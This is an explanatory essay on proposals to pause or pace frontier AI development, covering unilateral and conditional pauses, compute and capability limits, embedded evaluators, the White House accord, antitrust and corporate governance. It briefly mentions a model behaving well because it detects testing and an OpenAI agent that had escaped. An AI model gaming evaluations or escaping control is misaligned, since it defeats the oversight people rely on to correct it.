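Mowshowitz would say that the employee has to show an extraordinary reason to stay. He argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop, and ideally to tell everyone else to stop too.

This principle only determines who has to make the case. Alexander does offer the right kind of reason, that more people may survive if the careful company stays. But this depends on how much safer that company is and how much it speeds up the others, and nobody has measured either. The people best placed to estimate both work for the company, and many of them would lose a lot of money if the estimates showed that it should leave. Normally, a person who wants to expose others to a deadly risk doesn't get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is this uncertain and comes from people with a stake in the answer.

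Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone careful stopped, but a campaign rarely persuades everyone. He expects reasonable versions of this campaign to help even Plan C on balance, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. Public alarm that makes a global pause more likely could also, for example, make it easier for a careful company to justify a long delay to its shareholders.

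He also doesn't think the case for stopping depends entirely on Alexander's four claims, because there could be other reasons to stop. He says he is unsure about the first claim. He thinks there are good arguments that Plan C would almost certainly fail, but he doesn't find them convincing. Someone who did would have little reason to protect Plan C, so much of the disagreement may come from different estimates of how hard alignment is.

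Buterin's objection that every developer can reason its way into Plan C rests on an old moral rule that Alexander himself used to defend. *Contra Scott on SURA* states the rule as treating others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Stopping easily passes this test, because the danger would be gone if every developer stopped. Alexander can accept all this and still point out that other developers aren't following the rule, which may work badly when only the most careful ones do.

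### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman and says Alexander admits as much deep in his own post. Alexander has made a similar complaint about others. In his Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China pause together, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused alone.

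In Irving's version, a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the developer resumes training.

The company also defines the pause for itself, which Irving counts as an advantage. An agreement between companies needs a definition of "frontier training" that fits all of them, even though their teams and methods differ. A company acting alone can name the runs and teams it is stopping, which disrupts the rest of its work less. It would say that it hopes to adapt the definition with other companies and governments over time.

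Keeping the staff makes the pause cheaper to begin and easier to end. Existing models still have customers, so engineers can improve products and bring in revenue while no larger model is in training. If the company resumes, it doesn't have to rebuild its research teams. Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers that summer is some evidence that a large developer can reassign staff this way, although moving most of a capabilities department would be a much bigger job.

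This proposal is also unlike most of Alexander's analogies. A candidate who withdraws can't come back after the election, and a country that surrenders may not get another chance to fight, but a company can restart training after two weeks, as OpenAI did. A better comparison from war would be a ceasefire that one side declares for a fixed period and extends if the other side also stops firing.

### How likely does an answer have to be?

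A small calculation shows when such an offer is worth making. Suppose a pause that nobody follows does harm x, because the careful company loses ground to less careful ones. A pause that others follow does good g. Both could be in percentage points of catastrophe risk. If p is the chance that others follow, the expected benefit is

p × g − (1 − p) × x

which is positive when p is greater than x/(x + g). If x is 1 and g is 3, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A company could therefore expect its rivals to ignore it and still be right to try.

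| Type of pause | x | g | Chance of being followed must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Short trial that continues if rivals join | 0.25 | 3 | 8% |
| Short trial that ends on a fixed date regardless | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Halt that developers outside it soon overtake | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Halt by a company that was making nobody safer | 0 | 3 | 0% |

A short trial lowers x, since the company loses less ground before it gives up. But in the third row, everyone goes back to work after two weeks whatever happens, so a pause that others join also achieves much less, and the threshold stays the same. Irving's proposal has a lower threshold because the pause is short only if others don't join.

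Alexander and his critics disagree most about the last row. He assumes that x is positive, meaning that the world is worse off when a careful company falls behind. In the earlier illustrative example, a careful company's presence lowered the total risk by 0.8 percentage points if its rivals copied some of its safeguards and raised it by one point if they copied none. In the second case x is negative, so the company should stop even if it is certain that nobody will follow.

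The chance that rivals would follow is also hard to estimate. Suppose the pause works only if three rivals join, and each has an independent 60% chance of doing so. The chance that all three join is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is too low to justify the open-ended halt but high enough to justify the short trial. In reality, each company's decision would depend on the others'. The second company to stop would feel safer than the first, and the last might face a lot of pressure from its staff and the public.

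There is little historical evidence about Irving's idea. The 2023 open letter called for all leading developers to stop, and none did, but none was responding to a rival that had already stopped. OpenAI's halts in 2026 were for repairs, and Anthropic cut back training that summer after incidents of its own. These events don't show that the idea fails, but an optimist can't cite a case of one frontier developer stopping because another did.

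The length of the trial is also a problem. A rival that is a month behind has good reason to keep going until it catches up, and only then stop. If the leader's offer lasts two weeks, it may expire before joining looks attractive to the rival. A longer offer gives the rival time to catch up, but sets the leader back more. The leader would have to consider the size of its lead when choosing the length, and perhaps accept in advance that it would lose some of that lead even if the plan worked.

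### Promising to pause if others do

A conditional pause seems clearly better than pausing alone. A company that promises to stop when its rivals stop loses nothing if they refuse (zero in the notation above), so any chance of success justifies making the promise.

Irving replies that promises to stop if others do aren't simply easier to get. A company that stops alone has to control only its own work, while one that has made such a promise must later decide whether the others have really stopped. It must then give up valuable research because of that judgement, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

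OpenAI's behaviour in August shows how hard it could be to judge whether another company has halted. Suppose Anthropic had promised in June to halt frontier training if OpenAI did. By 18 August OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and apparently resumed it. Its largest planned run was on hold, but smaller ones were going ahead. Many tests of Astra had stopped, while others had passed the new security rules and continued. Anthropic's managers could have argued either that OpenAI had halted or that it hadn't, and they would have had a strong commercial reason to decide it hadn't, so that they could keep training their own models.

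Suppose a company thinks a real pause has a 40% chance of being followed, and that x is 1 and g is 3. The expected benefit of pausing is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. A conditional promise does equally well with half that chance, 20%, of leading to the same joint pause. If a short trial lowers x to 0.25, the promise needs a 35% chance to match the real pause, so the case for only promising to pause gets weaker as x falls.

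Irving's proposal doesn't remove the ambiguity, because at the end of the trial the company still has to decide whether its rivals have followed, and it will be under pressure to conclude that they haven't. By then, however, it has already stopped, its staff have other work, and everyone can see that it went first. That probably makes a longer pause easier than for a company with a huge training run under way, but investors who tolerated a trial might not tolerate an extension on uncertain evidence.

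A company could reduce the problem by writing down, before it stops, what it would accept as an answer. It might ask a rival to name the runs it had halted and let an outside assessor confirm that they were no longer using chips. The company would then have to guess less, but this would bring back part of the negotiation that Irving hoped to avoid, since a rival might reasonably want a say in what counts as an answer.

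### The duties of a company that keeps building

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses companies that decide not to stop. Soares describes a common excuse from AI leaders, who acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity but say that they can't stop its development and can do it more safely than the competition. He isn't confident about what is right for a company in that position, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the job for this reason also takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

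The argument is strong because it starts from the company's own justification. If building superintelligence is acceptable only because a race is under way, then the race is a terrible situation and the company should be trying to end it. A firefighter who says that a dangerous controlled burn is the only way to save a town should care when someone offers to put out the main fire. A company with a leading model, a lot of money and access to governments can do more about the race than almost anyone else.

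Soares thinks Anthropic falls short, partly because of how its leaders speak in public. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei, in Soares's account, changed the subject to whether a researcher who had recently resigned was mainly criticising Anthropic. This matters under Soares's standard because voters and politicians are less likely to end a race if the people running it won't say plainly how dangerous it is.

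In Anthropic's defence, Amodei has tried to change the circumstances. He has published two long essays calling for AI development to slow down, and the second proposes legislation with testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. But he also wrote in November that pausing or halting progress is "infeasible and undesirable", and whether it is feasible depends partly on what leading companies are prepared to do. Taken literally, "everything in your power" is an impossible standard, since a company can always do more. A fairer test is whether the company takes steps that require some sacrifice and have a realistic chance of changing its rivals' behaviour.

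A developer could pass that test without accepting Häggström's view that it must stop unconditionally. It could agree with Alexander's whole case for staying near the front and still announce that it would halt for a month, name the runs it would stop, and say what it would need to see from its competitors to stay stopped.

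## Slowing down together: what a pacing agreement needs

A company that halts alone can decide what to stop and when to start again, but rivals that slow down together have to agree on both. They need a limit that outsiders can measure, someone to check it, a penalty for breaking it and a rule for when it ends. By December 2026 developers had proposed several kinds of limit and started testing one way of checking, but they had said very little about penalties.

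### From the July statement to 12 September

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. It asks the American government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

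The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, so a person could sign while hoping that nobody would ever use them. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman wanted developers to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

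Two months later their employers appeared to agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

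The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The plan they endorsed has three steps. First, Amodei wants every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators continuous access. Next, he wants developers in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Praising the essay did not commit Musk, Altman or Hassabis to anything specific.

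More detailed proposals came on 30 November. Amodei's second essay outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

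Hassabis has favoured a standards body, which could write the common tests and definitions that all these plans need, but somebody else would have to inspect the companies and punish violations. OpenAI had not yet chosen between the plans. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals discussed in the industry, and the company could expect great difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree.

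### What to limit: computing power

The simplest limit would be on the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. But researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit slows progress without stopping it. A developer could also stay under the limit and improve its models through better reinforcement learning or large numbers of agents.

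A bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in the California legislature in December 2026 takes a broader approach. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research and development. The cap would cover training, experiments and running AI agents. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

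Including experiments and agents closes an obvious loophole, but a company could still meet a cap on research's share of computing power without doing less research. A cap on the amount wouldn't have this weakness. Suppose a company uses 70 units of computing power for research and 30 to serve customers, and the law allows half for research. The company could cut its research to 50 units, or it could keep all 70 by buying another 40 units for customers, since 70 is half of 140. The cap would therefore slow a company with few customers much more than one with fast-growing demand, and it would allow more research each year as the industry bought more chips.

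### What to limit: capability

OpenAI would limit a model's capabilities instead of the inputs to its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

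Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next fragment a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, its perplexity over the three fragments is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. It would get the same score if it had four equally likely fragments to choose from each time.

Raw perplexity scores from different companies aren't comparable, because they split text into fragments of different lengths. A perplexity of 8 on four-character fragments is 0.75 bits of uncertainty per character. A perplexity of 10 on five-character fragments is 0.66 bits, so the model with the worse score is better at predicting text. Developers would have to convert their scores to a common unit and test every model on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training.

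That problem is solvable. A harder one is that perplexity mainly measures the result of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can turn the same raw model into a far better programmer or hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and thousands of copies working together can do things that one copy can't. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage developers to put more effort into these other methods.

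Perplexity also gives no natural way to set a threshold "relative to people", since language models passed people at predicting text long ago. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity would then only label the levels, and a different test would decide which level is too high. Developers would have to agree on that test too, and OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be.

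### What to limit: AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit would bar developers from using a new model to improve future models for a fixed period. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.

The limit has little effect if a company needs a year to produce each generation of models, but it constrains the company more as development speeds up. Suppose each generation depends on help from the one before, so work on the next one can't begin until the wait is over.

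| Wait | Most generations in a year if building each takes 30 days | Most generations in a year if building takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | No limit |
| 14 days | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The main attraction of the idea is that it would cap the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement without anyone having to measure intelligence. The assumption behind the table overstates the slowdown, though, because developers can keep using older models for research while they wait, as they can during Anthropic's 14 days. One generation could also be a much bigger jump than another.

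A waiting period needs a precise start, too. If it started when a developer first finished a model, the developer could wait, improve the model substantially, and use the improved version immediately. Becker's bill also includes a waiting period, which would start when the developer last changed the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The safety exception is sensible but hard to enforce, because better tools for finding a model's faults can also help make it more capable.

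### Evaluators inside the company

A rival can't tell from a finished product whether its developer obeyed a waiting period. The rival would have to know what the developer's agents were doing on its internal network weeks earlier. Amodei therefore treats embedding evaluators in companies as the step that makes all the other promises checkable. He wants the evaluators to report incidents, assess training methods as well as finished models, and verify that a company follows its safety commitments.

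A pacing agreement begins with access to developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. Evaluators with this access can see much more than those who are given a model to test shortly before its release. They can ask researchers about a strange result, and they may notice problems that nobody thought to report.

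Access is useful only to people who know what to look for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise as a requirement, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. For example, a model may behave well because it has learned that someone is testing it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point to TechCrunch and added that evaluators need tests that others can repeat.

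Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Independence may be harder to ensure for a large consultancy, because it helps many businesses adopt AI and may want work from the companies it evaluates. Even METR depends on Anthropic for its invitation to work there.

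The last stage is reporting. METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can remove non-public information from the published version, but METR may then disclose the removal and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

Early results suggest that the evaluators are willing to disagree with their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgement few companies would choose to publish about themselves.

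The redactions are a bigger problem for a pacing agreement than for public accountability. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence because it might help other developers move faster, but an agreement would have to convince those same developers, who would have to take METR's word for it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Honest evaluators at two companies might therefore reach different verdicts on similar facts.

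Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have more power than METR, which can only publish its findings. The law gives them access, so a bank can't send them away, and they can order it to change what it does. Even legal powers don't guarantee that supervisors will act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

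### The White House accord and the missing penalty

The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control:

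- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with them.

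The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they keep these promises, outside evaluation will spread well beyond Anthropic, which would be an achievement. But none of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast companies build models, so a company could satisfy all four while doubling the speed of its research.

The accord also has no penalty for a signatory that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, treated the job as done. The text leaves room for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal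 force.

With so many overlapping plans, it is easy to mistake a request for a commitment.

| Plan | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| July employee statement | A request to the American government | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | A promise by Anthropic, which has begun to carry it out | Anthropic, by its own word |
| Coordination among democracies, then with China | A proposal by Amodei | Nobody |
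| Amodei's five principles, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | A request for legislation | Nobody unless Congress acts |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | A proposal by OpenAI to other developers | Nobody |
| Standards body | A proposal by Hassabis | Nobody |
| White House accord | A joint promise by six companies | The signatories, but not legally |
| SB 27 | A California bill | Nobody unless it passes |

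OpenAI's November proposal has the same gap as the accord. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how likely inspectors are to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden training run is worth $5 billion to a company and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of discovering it. The fine must be more than $20 billion to deter the company, because the company expects to pay it only a quarter of the time. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovery to three in four, a fine of $6.7 billion is enough. An agreement with weak inspection would therefore need penalties that no legislature is likely to pass.

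If one member cheats, the others could instead resume their own work as punishment. They wouldn't need a court to do this, and a company that values the slowdown will take the threat seriously. But carrying it out would end the slowdown for everybody, so members may overlook small violations. The threat also won't deter a company that never wanted to slow down.

Lawsuits are a third possibility. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei also says that liability isn't enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability can't enforce a pacing agreement, because if a developer breaks a waiting period without causing an accident, nobody has been injured and so nobody can sue.

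### When a limit ends

A waiting period ends on a set date, so everyone can plan around it and nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. But once the period ends, the model can be used even if researchers have just found a serious fault, unless another rule prevents it.

OpenAI prefers that each limit end when evidence supports ending it. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing a threshold, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This makes more sense as safety policy, but somebody has to decide what counts as enough. If the developer decides, a company with a finished model and impatient investors will be judging its own safeguards. If rivals decide, they have a commercial reason to keep the leader waiting. An outside body avoids both conflicts, provided it has access and expertise comparable to METR's.

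The idea that limits should rise with human abilities is also ambiguous, because a scientist who works with an AI assistant can do more than one who works alone. If the assistant's contribution counts as human ability, every better model raises the limit on the next one, and the limit may never stop anybody. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but they don't describe how.

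Accelerationists worry that officials will always find a reason to keep a limit in place. An agreement could address this by making each limit expire unless the members renewed it. People who wanted to continue the slowdown would then have to secure its renewal. This is good protection against a permanent ban, but it is dangerous if one impatient member can block renewal.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

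Competition (antitrust) law bars rival companies from agreeing to compete less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly postponed their next models by six months, customers would be left with older products, and a court might treat the agreement much like one between car makers to hold back a better engine. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

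Companies can usually share a method for detecting bioweapons requests with little legal risk, because doing so takes nothing away from customers. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is much closer to what the law forbids. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would allow.

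*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for joint pauses after failed safety tests, sets out four versions that differ mainly in how they bind developers. In the loosest, each developer pauses voluntarily, and only public pressure enforces the pause. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails. In the last, the law requires every developer to run the tests and to pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities.

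The legal risk is greatest in the two middle versions, where rivals make an agreement. Hiring a common auditor doesn't remove this risk, because companies can also collude through an intermediary. A purely voluntary pause is legally safer but easy to abandon. A legal duty is the safest option legally, because companies aren't conspiring when they obey the same law.

Competition law therefore pushes developers towards acting separately or asking for legislation. It partly excuses the lack of a joint slowdown, but it doesn't excuse a company for failing to announce its own limits, publish its own test results, or give evaluators access. Irving's idea of a pause that one company starts in the hope that others will follow also requires no agreement.

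The law also protects commercial competition, which, Altman and Brockman write, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. If a few companies were allowed to slow down together, they might also use that permission to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A narrow exemption would reduce this danger, for example by allowing companies to discuss test results and waiting periods but not prices, customers or products.

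### Hidden work and companies outside the agreement

A developer that wanted to cheat would have trouble hiding a very large training run from evaluators who work in its offices. They could add up the company's computing power and compare the total with the uses its staff report. Suppose the next model needs 60% of the company's chips for 30 days. If evaluators can account for all but 5% of the chips, a secret run on the rest would take 360 days.

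This works less well for chips that the company rents elsewhere under another name. It also misses research that needs few chips. A small team might secretly discover a training method that halves the computing power the next model needs, and the company could use it as soon as the agreement ended. Evaluators with access to research discussions might notice, but six evaluators can't read everything that hundreds or thousands of people write.

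Companies that never joined are another problem. The accord's signatories include the largest American developers but not Safe Superintelligence, Mistral or any Chinese company. A developer outside an agreement gains more as the members slow down further, because it can hire researchers who are frustrated by the slowdown and sell to customers who want the newest model.

A law can reach companies that refuse to sign, but it usually has a size threshold. Becker's bill would exempt any developer that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. That seems reasonable for now, since a small company is unlikely to overtake OpenAI. But if better methods make powerful models much cheaper to train, legislators may have to lower the threshold.

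Smaller companies also complain when large ones make the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the framework private, and smaller laboratories objected. Companies can't follow standards they aren't allowed to read, and outsiders can't easily tell whether secret standards protect the public or the companies that attended the meeting.

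### Checking compliance in China

Any American plan to slow down has to account for China. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as the American lead allows, because Chinese projects that don't slow down would otherwise pull ahead. The lead is perhaps eight months, so a slowdown of a year or two requires either slower Chinese progress or China's participation.

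Participation would mean little without verification, and the methods that might work at Anthropic would be harder to use between the United States and China. American evaluators with employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory would look like spies to Beijing, and Washington would feel the same about Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. Each country could appoint its own evaluators and share only their conclusions, but then each would have to rely on evaluators its rival chose.

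The two governments could instead monitor data centres and chips. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and an inspector could count chips without learning how a model works. The count would need to include chips made in China, smuggled chips, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Inspectors would also need some way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers, because a chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Neither side would be eager to install the other's monitoring equipment.

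The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. A hotline might prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would give officials who use it some practice in sharing unwelcome information, but it would not limit AI development or verify that either country was complying with a limit. Arms-control agreements have often grown out of small arrangements like this, but that usually took years, and Amodei worries about a takeover of the internet in the next six to twelve months.

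Amodei combines this diplomacy with tighter chip controls, and according to Mowshowitz he asks Congress for three bills on the subject. The controls add to Beijing's distrust of a joint slowdown, but Amodei would presumably answer that China has more reason to negotiate when it is behind. Either effect could be larger, and China had shown little interest in slowing down by the end of 2026.

### Sacks's challenge

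Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for pacing would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, and a rule that slows everyone down protects the companies already ahead.

The two companies have since done some of what Sacks demanded. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", though this was after an agent had escaped. Anthropic let in METR's evaluators, postponed its next model and adopted a 14-day wait. More than 100 Anthropic employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

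This is more than a publicity stunt would require, and much less than the two essays imply is necessary. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see a serious sacrifice.

Sacks's test also has a flaw, because a company's refusal to slow down alone doesn't show whether it is sincere. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would refuse, and so would one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but believed that going first would just give the lead to someone more careless. Voluntary slowing is better evidence of sincerity, and the evidence is stronger the more the company gives up by slowing.

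The rules companies ask for are more revealing. A developer seeking protection would want a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In November Amodei argued instead that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. His principles would also put the heaviest duties on companies like his own.

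That would be a strong reply to Sacks if Anthropic's lobbying had always matched it. The draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden many state laws, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite it only after safety advocates objected. The company may have corrected a drafting mistake, or it may have retreated because the public saw the draft. The text it supports when Congress takes up a bill will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

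## Boards, trusts and shareholders: can a company bind itself to caution?

A company's aims can change when its leaders leave or it needs money. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected this, and gave some power over the business to people who were not supposed to profit from it. This arrangement works only if those people can stop a profitable product and still keep their power after trying to use it.

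### The devices

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says these directors can sacrifice some profit for the public good if they do it modestly, subtly or occasionally. A public benefit corporation lets its directors make large, lasting sacrifices openly. Under Delaware law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

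The law doesn't specify how a board should weigh these interests when they conflict, and only shareholders can sue over the balance it strikes. The status therefore protects a cautious board from angry investors but doesn't force any board to be cautious. Other arrangements change who chooses the directors or what a safety body can order.

| Device | Who can use it, and against whom | Who can remove or overrule it |
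|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Directors, as a defence against shareholders who want more profit | Directors and shareholders, by changing the charter |
| Control by a nonprofit (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's directors, who can replace the company's directors | The nonprofit's directors, if two state attorneys general don't object |
| Safety committee with a veto (OpenAI) | Committee members, against the company's management | The same people, on the same condition |
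| Trust that appoints directors (Anthropic) | Trustees, who can replace a majority of the board | A large majority of shareholders before the 2026 listing; founders and employees together since then |
| Founders' special share (Anthropic) | The founders, against all other shareholders | Nobody while most founders remain; it lapses after they leave |
| Profit cap (OpenAI, 2019 to 2025) | Nobody has to use it, because it limits investors' returns automatically | The nonprofit's directors, who gave it up in 2025 |

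OpenAI capped investors' profits to change their incentives. Its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. But few investments grow a hundredfold, and investors who hadn't reached the cap still had the usual reasons to want fast growth.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

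Few boards have had more formal independence than OpenAI's had in 2019. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to accept $1 billion from Microsoft, its directors moved the business into a new company that they controlled. The directors had no duty to make money for the company's investors, and OpenAI warned them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors also chose their own successors, so investors couldn't vote them out.

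On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. Microsoft, which by then owned 49% of the company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer argued that the board couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

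Two days later Microsoft said that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to run a new AI laboratory. On 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

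Nobody had legally overruled the board. Microsoft had no board seat, but it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and the chips to continue their work. If they had accepted, the directors would have been in charge of an empty company. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal arranged by the investor Thrive Capital, which campaigned for Altman's return.

The board made its own position worse by giving the staff no detailed reasons, surprising its largest investor and having no successor whom employees would accept. A better-prepared board might have won. The episode is also an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the directors were removing an executive, not stopping a product. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason, but Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead.

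Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the business that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. It then gave the Israeli business permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. A later owner introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

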